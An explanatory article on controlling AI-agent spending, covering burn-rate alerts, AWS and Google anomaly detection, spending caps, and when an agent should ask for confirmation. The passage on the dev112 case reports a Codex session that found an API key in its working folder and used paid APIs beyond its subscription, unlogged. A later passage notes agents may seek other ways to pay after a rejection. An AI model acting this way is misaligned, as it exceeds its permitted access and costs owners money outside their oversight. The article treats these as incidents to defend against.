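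Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $90 an hour. Its spending passes the five-minute limit after about a minute and the one-hour limit after about 13 minutes, at which point the rule triggers. At the DN42 agent's average of $272 an hour, the rule would trigger after just over four minutes. Both times assume that the software counts costs as the agent incurs them rather than waiting for billing data, which can arrive hours later.

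The long window keeps a short burst of ordinary work from setting off the alarm, and the short window turns the alarm off soon after overspending stops. If the owner stops the loop at 2:20, the past hour's spending stays above $19.20 until 3:07, but the past five minutes' spending falls below $1.60 by 2:24. Without the short window, the alarm would continue for 47 minutes after the loop stopped.

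Google advises against rules that trigger only when a problem continues without interruption for a set time, because a brief return to normal resets the clock. In its example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers a rule that requires ten minutes of continuous failure. An agent that pauses between bursts of wasteful calls could avoid triggering a spending rule in the same way.

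One burn rate isn't enough either. A loop that costs $19 an hour never reaches the 14.4 threshold, yet it would spend the whole $960 in just over two days. Google therefore adds slower rules, and Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* documents a similar arrangement in a commercial monitoring product, with a short window one-twelfth as long as the long one. For the example budget, Google's four rules translate as follows:

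| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Spending that triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | $19.20 in an hour |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | $48 in six hours |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | $96 in a day |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | $96 in three days |

The six-hour rule would catch the $19-an-hour loop after about two and a half hours. The three-day rule is a poor fit for this agent, however. Normal spending from Monday through Wednesday totals at least $115, so the rule would trigger every week.

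The mismatch exists because a healthy service uses little of its error budget, which is an allowance for failures, while ordinary work is supposed to use up a spending budget. An owner can drop the three-day rule or apply it only to spending above the baseline. Doubling the budget to $1,920 would also stop the rule from triggering in normal weeks, but it would raise the one-hour threshold to $38.40.

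Small budgets also trigger alerts too easily. Google points out that if a service receives ten requests an hour, a single failure produces a burn rate of 1,000 and an immediate alert. Likewise, an agent with a monthly budget of $50 would trigger the one-hour rule by buying a single $2 report. A minimum dollar amount solves this, as it does for daily totals.

### Why rare false alarms add up

Suppose a company has 20 agents and checks each one's spending every hour. That makes 480 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the company can expect:

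480 × 0.01 × 30 = 144 false alarms a month

If one real incident happens in that month and the rule catches it, only one alarm in 145 is genuine. Google uses "precision" for the share of alarms that are genuine and "recall" for the share of real incidents that set off an alarm. This rule has 100% recall but only 0.7% precision, despite its 1% error rate, because the checks vastly outnumber the incidents.

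Statistical rules often use a much looser standard than 1%. DoiT, which sells tools for managing cloud costs, illustrates its normal range with a 90% prediction interval, which is meant to contain 90% of possible new values. If half of the remaining 10% fall above the range, checking 50 services once a day produces 75 false alarms a month, unless a minimum dollar amount filters some out.

Requiring two alarms in a row helps less than it seems to, because false alarms tend to come in runs. An agent that is busy at ten o'clock is often still busy at eleven. The requirement would cut 144 false alarms to about 1.4 only if the checks were independent. Raising the minimum excess is more dependable, and its cost is easy to state in dollars.

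The best way to estimate a proposed rule's false-alarm rate is to apply it to old bills and count how often it would have triggered on harmless days. Two weeks of bills are too few. The rule with a ratio of two and a $30 minimum never triggers on the 14 days in the example, but a rule that wrongly flags one day in ten would also not trigger in 14 days about 23% of the time.

### How AWS and Google Cloud define an anomaly

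The two companies compare a customer's costs with a forecast based on that customer's own history. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection makes this forecast with machine learning. AWS (2025) announced in November that the detector now compares the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods on previous days whenever new cost data arrive. Previously it compared unfinished calendar days with full-day totals, which delayed detection. AWS expects the change to reduce false alarms but gives no figures. AWS (2025) also announced in July that the detector can now distinguish one-time costs from recurring ones, which should help with monthly bills.

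Detecting an anomaly and sending an alert are separate steps. By default, AWS alerts new users only if spending is more than 40% above the forecast and the excess is more than $100. That minimum suits larger accounts. The $60 Saturday is more than 400% above normal, but it triggers no alert because the excess is only $48.50. The Wednesday with a $90 loop doesn't trigger one either. Customers can change both numbers and, according to the AWS user guide, join the two conditions with "and" or "or". The owner in the example should keep "and" and lower the minimum to about $30. With "or", the $17 Saturday would trigger an alert because it is 48% above normal.

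AWS also gives each anomaly a severity, which users could mistake for the size of the loss. According to the guide, a small spike after consistent spending counts as high severity, and a big spike after irregular spending counts as low. The harmless launch day could therefore rank above a large loss in an account with erratic bills.

Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* defines anomalies as spikes or deviations from expected spending, judged against historical patterns. For standard anomalies, an administrator can set both a dollar amount and a percentage, such as $200 and 20%. Google added a faster detector, Early Anomalies, for AI services. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) explains that this detector builds a seasonal baseline of daily costs for each service in a project and compares it with estimates of the current cost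 made before the final figures are ready.

Google sets the thresholds for Early Anomalies and customers can't change them, so the owner of a small agent can't tell in advance whether a $48.50 excess would count. Customers can tell Google that the increase in a standard anomaly was real but expected, for example because of a launch or a planned purchase, but they can't give feedback on Early Anomalies.

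Some companies build their own detectors. Google Cloud describes one at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, that learns seasonal patterns from past bills and forecasts upper and lower bounds for spending. When spending exceeds the upper bound, the team uses both the percentage and the dollar amount to judge how serious it is. That order makes sense because the forecast can identify an unusual day, and the team can then use the dollar amount to decide whether the excess matters.

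A detector also misses spikes in spending it doesn't monitor. AWS (2026) extended its detector only in August to other companies' models on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Before that, an agent that used Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock could run up a large token bill without setting off the detector.

### When the baseline is missing or wrong

A new project has no normal spending to compare with. AWS needs at least 10 days of data before it can detect anomalies in a service. If the DN42 operator had never rented servers from AWS before, the AWS detector would not have flagged the $6,531.30 day. An earlier version of the Google Cloud documentation set a minimum of six months of history for each project, but the current version mentions no minimum. When the expected spending is zero, the ratio is undefined, and AWS displays "N/A" instead of a percentage.

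Until a project has enough spending history, the owner can use a plan instead. A project expected to cost $300 in its first month has a budget of $10 a day, and the burn-rate rules work from the first hour because they need only a budget. A similar project's costs can also serve as a temporary baseline. Missing history matters more for agents than for people, because an agent with the right permissions can create new projects and start new services by itself. The owner should therefore watch the account's total as well as its parts. The total alone isn't enough because, as AWS notes, an equal fall in server costs can hide a rise in storage costs.

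A price change can make a baseline wrong overnight. FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon Bedrock cut the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input tokens and 33.3% for output tokens, in a promotion running until at least 21 November. If the old prices then return, input will cost 25% more and output 50% more. If the example agent uses this model and spends 80% of its money on input at the promotional price, its costs would rise by 30% with no change in its work. A typical weekday would cost about $52.65, and the rule with a threshold of $51.62 would flag six of the ten weekdays in the example.

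To avoid this, the software can store the number of tokens of each type and recalculate the baseline at current prices. Token counts alone would not be enough, because an agent can switch to a more expensive model and use the same number of tokens. In June, AWS (2026) added a tool that determines whether a change in usage or in rates caused an anomaly. It helps the owner understand an alarm but doesn't prevent it.

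A new model can change usage as well as price. At JetBrains, a model released during the study accounted for 45% of all token spending within two weeks. Agarwal and colleagues found that weeks on the newer model also used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. They recommend revising budgets after a model release, and baselines need revising too. An owner who knows the date of the switch can raise the baseline in advance, then recalculate it from actual spending after a few weeks.

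A slow loop is harder to deal with because it can become part of the baseline. Suppose a forgotten task starts to waste $25 a day, or about $750 a month. A typical weekday now costs $65.50, which is neither twice the old median nor $30 above it, so the rule doesn't flag it. After two weeks, all ten weekdays in the baseline include the waste. The median is now $65.50, and the weekday threshold has risen from $81 to $131, which makes the next spike harder to detect.

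Comparing spending with a fixed reference, such as the average from a month somebody has checked, prevents this drift. The software can then add up the daily excess. A loop that wastes $25 a day reaches $100 on the fourth day, while ordinary ups and downs largely cancel out. The $960 monthly budget is a cruder safeguard, because it wouldn't run out until day 17 with the loop running. The owner should also remove confirmed incidents from the history, so that an accident in March doesn't raise the threshold for April.

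The drawback of a fixed reference is that it also flags healthy growth. AWS (2020) promised that its detector would recognise gradual cost increases and also allow for a customer's natural growth. Those aims conflict if the detector uses only amounts of money. A task that wastes $25 a day and a new customer whose questions cost $25 a day add the same amount to the bill. To tell them apart, someone has to check what the agent spent the money on.

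## How soon a spike can be seen and what should happen then

The software can't apply a spending threshold until it has a figure to compare with it. That figure can come from an estimate made before the action, a meter in the harness, the provider's log of events, or the bill. The estimate leaves the most time to act, but the bill covers the most spending, so an operator usually needs more than one source.

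### Four places to measure spending

Only an estimate can stop waste before any money is spent. For a purchase, the harness reads the price from the tool call. For a call to an AI model, it can calculate a maximum cost from the length of the input and a limit it sets on the length of the answer. At $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, a call with 50,000 tokens of input and an answer of at most 10,000 costs no more than 8 cents. The tests by Bai and colleagues showed that estimates for whole tasks are far less reliable, so the harness should check each call.

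A meter adds up what the calls actually cost. AI services usually report the number of tokens with each answer, and the harness can multiply it by the price within seconds. If ten agents share a budget with $4 left and check the balance at the same moment, each may send a $3 call, for a total of $30. To prevent this, the meter can set aside each call's maximum cost before the call is sent, then release whatever the call didn't use.

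Some companies build this kind of control themselves. HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale* describes how Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, began enforcing real-time limits on each engineer's Amazon Bedrock spending. One engineer running an agent in a loop could use more tokens in a few hours than a team did in a week.

A meter in the harness misses calls that don't pass through it. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes a bill of about $453 that arose this way. In July 2026, dev112 split a large image and video job among ten Codex sessions and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a usage limit. One session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's API directly, using a key from a settings file in its working folder. The API charges for every token, and in one day the scripts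 sent 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens. They also called Google's Gemini models, at a cost dev112 couldn't separate from ordinary use.

The agent had started separate programs that made these calls, so Codex's own request log contained none of them. Dev112 found the charges on the billing dashboard.

This is one user's account, though it quotes billing records and the session's transcript. OpenAI's support staff confirmed only that the company bills such scripts separately from the subscription. Dev112 believes the agent turned to the paid API because it had reached the subscription limit, but judging by the line numbers of the quoted excerpts, some of the scripts' code came before the limit message. If so, requiring the agent to ask when it reached the limit would have been too late. Requiring it to ask before using the paid key would have worked in either case, provided it couldn't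 read the key without approval.

The provider's event log covers requests from any program that uses the account. InfoQ notes that AWS's log records a new server or a model call within minutes. The log lists actions without their costs, so software has to look up the prices or apply a simpler rule, such as an alert for any large server. The owner may also have to switch logging on beforehand. Dev112 hadn't done so, and had no examples to send when OpenAI's support staff asked for them.

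A log can give warning before any money is spent. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on thefts investigated by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In several of them, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers used stolen keys to turn them on. Logs can show when a service is turned on, and an alert at that point could arrive before most of the charges. One group also tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, so there is reason to watch for new callers as well as large sums.

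A spike shows up last in the bill, which includes spending that the harness never handled and uses the customer's actual prices. But AWS Budgets, a tool for setting spending limits, relies on billing data that can be 24 hours old, so even an automatic response to a breached budget can come after most of the money has been spent.

### What each hour of delay costs

If an agent spends at a steady rate, the loss is:

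loss = spending rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

The loop that costs $90 an hour would run for 32 hours and lose $2,880 if the billing data took 24 hours to arrive and the owner left the alert unanswered for another eight. A meter that applies the one-hour burn-rate rule would pause the agent after about 13 minutes and limit the loss to about $19.

Real incidents can be much faster. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a Mandiant case study of an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 API calls costing about $50,000 in total, which is over $830 a minute, or roughly $3.30 a call. This is a trade press report about an anonymous company, so outsiders can't check the bill.

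The table applies the formula to the $90 loop, to the $14,000 that thieves spent in a day on a small agency's Bedrock account, and to the accounting agent.

| How the spending stops | Total time | At $90 an hour | At $14,000 a day | At $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness pauses the agent | 1 minute | $1.50 | $10 | $833 |
| A log alert arrives after 5 minutes and the owner acts 10 minutes later | 15 minutes | $22.50 | $146 | $12,500 |
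| A billing alert arrives after 24 hours and the owner acts 8 hours later | 32 hours | $2,880 | $18,667 | $1.6 million |

The last figure assumes that no card limit or other control stops the spending. An alert isn't enough for an agent that can make expensive calls quickly. As the right-hand column shows, even an owner who responds within ten minutes loses thousands of dollars.

InfoQ's account of the $14,000 case comes from a consultant's LinkedIn post. The agency had built a chatbot meant to use Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS had made all models available by default. One commenter pointed out that an AWS budget action could take hours to take effect, by which time the thieves could have spent the whole sum. Anomaly detection set up for Bedrock alone would have shortened the delay, and a key that worked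 only for Haiku would have reduced the spending rate.

The largest thefts are too fast even for the accounting agent. According to Help Net Security, a criminal supplying stolen keys to a resale service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim owed nearly $1 million, or about $2,000 a minute.

Slow detection can be just as expensive. An attacker got an API key from an agent at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and used it for about three weeks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* gives METR's estimate that the credits would have been worth about $600,000. Over some 500 hours, that averages less than $1,200 an hour, a small fraction of the accounting agent's rate. A one-day billing delay explains little of the three weeks. Detection time also includes the wait until somebody looks at the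 figures and recognises that they are wrong.

How quickly an owner can stop an agent depends on what they can do from where they are. Summer Yue couldn't stop her email agent from her phone, and Security Boulevard's *Meta's AI Safety Chief Couldn't Stop Her Own Agent* (2026) argues that every agent in live use needs a remote stop that overrides whatever it is doing. If the owner can only stop the agent from a computer 40 minutes away, the trip adds $60 to the cost of the $90 loop.

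The formula underestimates the loss when an agent's hourly spending keeps rising. Suppose an agent starts with one $90-an-hour process and launches another every hour. Over eight hours it spends $3,240, whereas a single process would have cost $720. Halving the response time to four hours cuts the loss by 72%, to $900, compared with a 50% cut for a single process. Early detection is therefore worth more for agents that can create servers or start copies of themselves.

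The meter can also track measures other than dollars. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, suggests limiting the number of calls as well as the total cost. In his illustration, the accounting agent stops at call 200, which at its average speed and price would have taken less than a minute and cost about $670. Churchill's company runs agents and his article promotes its methods, but readers can check this arithmetic themselves. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends alerts for sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may mean that someone is manipulating or overloading the system.

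### Which providers' limits stop spending

A spending limit in an account's settings may not stop spending. Dev112's OpenAI account had a $600 spend limit, alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic card payments. The July bill still came to $812.47, about 35% over the limit. Dev112 doesn't know why and now treats such limits only as warnings.

During the incident, OpenAI charged the card three times to top up the account, for a total of $329.25. Turning off automatic top-ups would probably have made the prepaid balance a firmer limit, since the API can refuse requests when credit runs out. The subscription limit eventually stopped the session, but it had no effect on the API key, and a limit on one payment method is of little use if the agent has access to another.

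Google has more than one kind of spending cap. *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* describes a user who set an €8 cap in AI Studio, Google's site for trying out models, before giving a research agent a long document. The agent reported an error and no charge appeared. Four days later, Google emailed to say it had paused the service because of the cap. By then the user was €138 overdue, and the bill included more than 26 million input tokens.

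The user had expected the cap to take effect within about ten minutes. They infer from the bill that the agent kept running for 92 hours and that the charges then arrived all at once. If so, the cap couldn't have taken effect sooner, because the costs hadn't been recorded. Disabling the API key after the failure may not have helped, since the job was already running on Google's computers. This is again one user's account, though others replied that their jobs had also run on indefinitely. Google's support staff agreed to waive part of the bill.

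In July 2026, Google announced a separate spending cap for Google Cloud, in public preview. It covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Nambi writes that, for AI services, the cap takes effect within minutes of spending reaching the limit. Google emails the account's administrators at 50%, 80% and 100% of the limit, and the block stays in place until a person lifts it. The cap doesn't delete anything or stop fixed charges that the customer has already committed to.

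"Within minutes" is fast enough for only some agents. If a cap acts ten minutes late, a $90-an-hour loop exceeds it by $15, but the accounting agent would have exceeded it by more than $8,000. An owner can allow for the delay by setting the cap lower, for example at $85 if they can afford to lose $100 to the $90-an-hour loop.

AWS now offers a slow limit, in AWS Budgets, and a fast one, in Bedrock Gateway, which it announced in December 2026. Goldstuck reports that the Gateway shows spending within minutes and can stop it automatically at the limit. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) says instead that administrators can "issue a block" when someone reaches a limit. Customers should check which applies to their own settings, because if a block waits for an administrator, spending can continue until the administrator responds.

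Bedrock customers can use the Gateway to limit spending on models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude. It can't limit spending on a key bought directly from Anthropic, because those requests never pass through AWS. Dev112 had instead relied on the agent to ask before spending money. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had always done so in their experience, and they assumed that Codex would too. Even if Claude Code does always ask, that doesn't replace a provider's cap.

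All these limits work only if someone turns them on. Amazon sells cost controls to other companies, but The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* attributes Amazon's own overrun to using an expensive model by default and leaving the guardrails off.

### Whether a hard cap makes confirmation unnecessary

A hard cap that takes effect promptly works while everyone is asleep and interrupts nobody until the money runs out. But a $50 cap makes confirmation unnecessary only if the owner can afford to lose $50, money is the only possible harm, the agent can safely stop at any point, and the owner knows the right cap in advance.

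Agents often do harm beyond the money they spend. Deleting a customer's records costs nothing, so a spending cap will never prevent it. The accounting agent's loop ran up a bill and disrupted live business transactions, and Churchill adds that the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. Stopping it after 200 calls would have cut the bill by about 99%, but some of those calls might already have changed the accounts. AWS sells separate tools for the two problems. Alongside the Gateway, it announced Greenlight, which, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), turns plain-language instructions into rules that software can check independently of the model. An operator could use such rules to block an action that costs nothing.

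Stopping midway is safe for some tasks and wasteful or dangerous for others. If an agent is summarising 1,000 documents and stops after 600, the owner still has 600 summaries. But if a calculation needs $100 of computing and produces nothing until it finishes, a cap that stops it at $90 wastes the $90. A confirmation request at that point would let the owner decide whether to spend the last $10. Stopping can do more harm when an agent is moving customer records between two databases, because both may be left incomplete.

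A cap can also stop work unrelated to the agent. Google's cap blocks a whole service within a project, so if an agent and a shop's customer chatbot share that service, both stop. Suppose the chatbot earns $500 an hour in profit and nobody lifts the block for eight hours. The shop loses $4,000, whereas the $90-an-hour loop would have cost $720 in that time. Google suggests trying the caps first in test or development environments, where an outage does less damage. In live use, giving each agent its own project keeps its cap from stopping other work.

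The system may even stop everything because of a false figure. nocode.tech's *AI Infrastructure Is a House of Cards*, an opinion piece, describes an AWS fault that showed small customers enormous estimated bills, including one of $1.7 billion for a developer who normally paid about $5. According to the piece, such estimates could have triggered automatic budget actions and shut down working systems, though it doesn't report that this happened. A cap that can switch off live services should therefore require a second sign of trouble, such as a matching rise in logged activity.

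The last assumption, that the owner knows the right cap in advance, fails most often for new work. The AI Studio user hadn't used the model before and guessed at a cap of €1, then guessed again at €8 after the agent failed without showing a charge. Companies with finance departments also guess wrong. ITPro reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, then limited individual users' spending. If Uber had enforced the annual budget as a hard cap, its AI work would have stopped for the remaining eight months, whether or not it was worth the money.

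The problem is milder for a familiar workload. Suppose an agent normally costs $960 a month and has a monthly cap of $1,000. If it gets stuck in a loop on the first day, it can waste almost the whole month's money before the cap stops it, and then it can do no useful work until the next month. A daily cap of $50 would limit the waste but would also stop the agent on a busy day that costs $55. Raising the daily cap and asking for confirmation at a lower amount lets the owner approve the busy day and stop the loop.

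The case for using only a cap is strong when all three assumptions hold. An agent that tests ideas in an isolated environment, with copied data, a prepaid $50 and no access to email or customers, needs no confirmation for spending because the owner has already accepted the worst result. A cap also protects better than confirmation when spending is too fast for anyone to answer a request, or when a thief is using the key and no request will appear. For an agent that works on live data or shares its services with customers, the cap should limit the loss from a missed or mistaken approval.

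### When nobody answers

A confirmation request needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. AgentRisk, an anonymous online list of controls for agents that handle money, recommends rejecting a transaction if nobody approves it within a set number of minutes. The list has little authority, but the recommendation is sound for new spending. If silence counted as approval, the request would only alert the owner and delay the transaction, and every transaction requested while the owner was asleep would go through.

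Rejecting an agent's next action doesn't stop charges from resources that are already running. Suppose an agent has used a $40-an-hour server for six hours and asks to exceed its budget. Keeping the server running while it waits costs $320 if the owner takes eight hours to reply, but shutting it down immediately may lose $240 worth of work. It is better for the agent to save its progress before asking and for the harness to shut the server down after 30 minutes without an answer, which costs $20 plus a little for storage. If the work can't be saved, waiting is worthwhile only if the owner is likely to reply within six hours.

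Rejecting a request can do harm when the action has a deadline. If an agent asks at 11 pm to renew a shop's $15 web address, which expires at midnight, and no one answers, the shop could go offline. The agent should ask several days earlier, or the owner can approve the renewal in advance. For larger sums, the harness can send the request to a second person before time runs out, provided that person has the authority to approve it and enough information to refuse.

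The agent also has to treat a rejection as the end of that attempt. Otherwise, an agent that is good at getting around obstacles may look for another way to pay. Dev112 now tells agents not to use paid services, and to record their progress and stop when they reach a usage limit. Dev112 also disabled the keys in the working folder, which is the stronger measure.

An approval that arrives after the deadline shouldn't trigger the original action. By then the price may have changed, another agent may have done the job, or the loop that made the request may have made 50 more. The harness should cancel the old request and, if the action is still needed, make a new one that includes the current price and the amount already spent.

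## Where to set the threshold for asking

A confirmation request takes up a person's time even when the answer is yes, so it is worth making only if it prevents more loss than it causes. That depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is harmful
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- d, the catch rate, which here means the share of harmful actions that the person refuses
- c, the cost of the interruption
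- f, the chance that the person refuses a harmless action
- V, the value lost when that happens

### The expected-cost rule

If the harness lets the action through without asking, the average loss is p × L. If it asks, the owner pays for the interruption every time, still suffers the harmful actions that the person misses, and sometimes loses a good action to a mistaken refusal:

average cost of asking = c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × V

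Asking is the better choice when this total is smaller than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives the rule:

ask when p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

The left side is the loss that a request prevents on average, and the right side is what the request costs.

Suppose one action in 200 is harmful (p = 0.5%), a request takes two minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour (c = $2), and the person never refuses a good action (f = 0). With a catch rate of 80%, asking pays when the possible loss is above:

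$2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = $500

If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a figure from the research on confirmation fatigue, the threshold rises to about $2,940. A careless reviewer is therefore a reason to ask less often. About 86% of the harmful actions above the new threshold would still get through, so the owner would need some other protection, such as a hard cap.

Mistaken refusals also raise the threshold. If an attentive reviewer turns down 2% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes $100 of work, the right side of the rule grows from $2 to $3.99, and the threshold rises to roughly $1,000.

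The rule compares averages. An owner who would go out of business after losing $50,000 should enter a larger figure for L.

### How a spike changes the threshold

The chance of harm varies between actions, and a sudden rise in spending is evidence that it has gone up. Suppose 500 out of 100,000 actions are harmful, and a spike detector flags 80% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags 400 harmful actions and 1,990 harmless ones, so a flagged action has about a 17% chance of being harmful (400 in 2,390). This lowers the threshold for asking from $500 to about $15.

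Only 100 of the 97,610 unflagged actions are harmful, so the threshold for unflagged actions rises to about $2,440. The owner can replace the single $500 threshold with a low one during spikes and a high one the rest of the time.

Even a threshold of $15 per action is too high to stop a loop of model calls that cost six cents each. During a spending spike, the agent has to request approval for its next actions together. If it is spending $90 an hour, asking to continue for another hour costs $2 and prevents an average loss of about $12.

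### When more requests protect less

The catch rate, treated so far as a fixed number, depends partly on the threshold. A lower threshold means more requests, so people pay less attention to each one.

Suppose an agent takes two actions a day that could each lose $10,000, eight that could each lose $2,000 and 30 that could each lose $600. Each action has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and each request for confirmation costs $2. At a catch rate of 80%, the threshold is a potential loss of $500, so under the rule the agent should ask about all 40 actions.

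| Actions that need approval | Requests a day | Catch rate | Average loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 and above | 10 | 80% | $144 | $20 | $124 |
| $600 and above, if attention holds up | 40 | 80% | $216 | $80 | $136 |
| $600 and above, if attention falls | 40 | 50% | $135 | $80 | $55 |

Asking about the 30 smaller actions as well as the ten largest saves the owner another $12 a day if the reviewer stays just as careful. If the catch rate falls to 50%, the owner loses $69 a day compared with asking about only the ten largest, mostly because the reviewer misses more of the mistakes among those ten. The extra requests cause a net loss once the catch rate drops below about 76%.

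Recalculating the threshold from the latest catch rate doesn't solve this, because the threshold would alternate between $800 and $500. At a 50% catch rate, the formula gives $800, which removes the $600 actions from review. With only ten requests a day, the reviewer's catch rate recovers to 80%, so the threshold returns to $500 and the $600 actions come back. The owner should instead compare the total net benefit of each possible threshold, as in the table, using the catch rate expected at the number of requests that threshold would produce.

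### Chow's reject rule and Horvitz's two thresholds

The idea of weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of passing a decision on comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading smudged or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine could reject a character instead of guessing, and Chow looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise.

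*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier can choose one of two answers or reject the case, and the penalty for rejecting is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The classifier should answer if it is more than 80% sure of either option and reject otherwise. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule for errors with different penalties, which is to reject when even the best answer has a higher expected penalty than rejecting.

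Under Chow's rule, an agent should ask before acting when p × L > c, where p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking. This is the expected-cost rule for a reviewer who catches every harmful action and never refuses a good one. Chow's cost of rejection is fixed and doesn't separately account for how well the reviewer handles the problem.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies similar reasoning to an assistant that could ask its user a question. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wanted the help and another for when they didn't. LookOut averaged the two values, weighted by their probabilities,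 and chose the option with the highest average.

For example, suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth the reverse, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and open the calendar if it is above 80%. These limits are the same as in the character-reading case because asking is again worth 0.2 less than the right choice. Horvitz noted that the limits should change with circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting in that case.

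LookOut's worst mistake was an unwanted calendar window, whereas an agent with a payment card can do real damage. But the two thresholds carry over, because the harness can also refuse an action without asking. A refusal costs V whenever the action was harmless. Suppose a harmful action would lose $5,000 and a harmless one is worth $50 to the user. With a catch rate of 80%, a $2 interruption and no mistaken refusals, the harness should:

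- allow the action if the chance of harm is below 0.05%
- ask if it is between 0.05% and about 4.6%
- refuse if it is higher

If the reviewer's catch rate is 13.6%, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.3% and 1.1%. With a poor reviewer, more of the safer actions should proceed without confirmation and more of the riskier ones should be forbidden.

### A fixed three-part rule

Estimating these quantities for every action takes work. A much simpler rule is for the agent to ask first when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the action would exceed the budget. The first condition stands in for p and the other two for L. Because any one condition is enough, a trivial action can trigger a request, while a large one can proceed without a request if it falls just short of all three.

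The table compares this rule with the expected-cost rule, assuming a catch rate of 80%, a cost of $2 per interruption, no mistaken refusals and a budget of $5,000.

| Action | Chance of harm | Possible loss | Loss prevented by asking | Expected-cost rule | Three-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a thank-you note | 1% | $5 | $0.04 | Allow | Ask, because it is irreversible |
| Choose a picture for a draft web page | 30% | $2 | $0.48 | Allow | Ask, because confidence is low |
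| Start servers that would cost $3,000 before anyone noticed a mistake | 0.5% | $3,000 | $12 | Ask | Allow |
| Permanently delete a customer's files | 1% | $10,000 | $80 | Ask | Ask |

The simple rule still has advantages. A programmer can build it in an afternoon, the owner can predict what it will do, and an auditor can check whether the harness followed it. It is also harder for a hostile web page to manipulate, provided ordinary software determines which actions are irreversible or over budget.

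Confidence is the weakest of the three conditions because the agent usually rates its own confidence. An agent that has misunderstood its task may be quite sure of the wrong action. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, a column about agents that buy advertising, Popov likewise doesn't count an agent's own confidence score as independent validation.

Whether the rule's simplicity is worth the loss of precision depends mainly on how many needless requests it produces. Three a day cost $6, which is little reason to build anything better. At 100 a day, they cost $200, and the reviewer will probably stop reading requests, including the important ones. The rule is also a reasonable start for a new agent with no record from which to estimate p.

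Setting a minimum loss for each condition would remove most of the needless requests. For example, the harness might require confirmation for any action that could lose more than $500, or more than $15 when spending is unusually high. This rule is nearly as simple, and it gives the right answer for all four actions in the table.

### Why the threshold must count totals

An agent that makes fifty $19 purchases spends $950 without reaching a $20 per-purchase threshold. It can do this without trying to evade the threshold, for example by buying reports that cost $19 each or by retrying a purchase that went through the first time.

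The remedy is a counter that adds up spending since the last approval. With a $100 limit, the agent can make five $19 purchases without asking, but the sixth needs approval because it would bring the total to $114. Over fifty such purchases, the agent would ask eight times, compared with never under the $20 threshold and fifty times if every purchase needed approval.

The expected-cost rule can also help choose the limit. Money already spent is beyond the reviewer's control, so a request protects only the next allowance. At a catch rate of 80% and $2 a request, asking is justified for a $500 allowance if there is at least a 0.5% chance that the agent will waste it. For a $100 allowance, the chance has to be at least 2.5%. The $100 limit suits a new or unreliable agent, while one with a good record can have the $500 limit.

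### How European payment law counts small payments

European banks have applied a rule of this kind for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets technical standards for strong customer authentication, in which a customer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Article 16 lets payment providers skip this step for a remote payment of up to €30. One of two further conditions must also hold:

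- the customer's previous remote payments since the last authentication total no more than €100
- there have been no more than five of those payments in a row

Fifty payments of €19 would produce seven authentications under either condition. Both count only previous payments, so the first six go through without authentication, the seventh needs it, and the count then restarts.

The two conditions set different limits for other payment amounts. A thief could make 101 payments of €1 under the first condition but only six under the second. With €30 payments, the thief could take €120 under the first and €180 under the second. An agent's owner can avoid both weaknesses by requiring approval when either the total or the number of payments exceeds its limit. The owner should also include the proposed payment in the total, because under the European wording a customer who has spent exactly €100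 can spend another €30.

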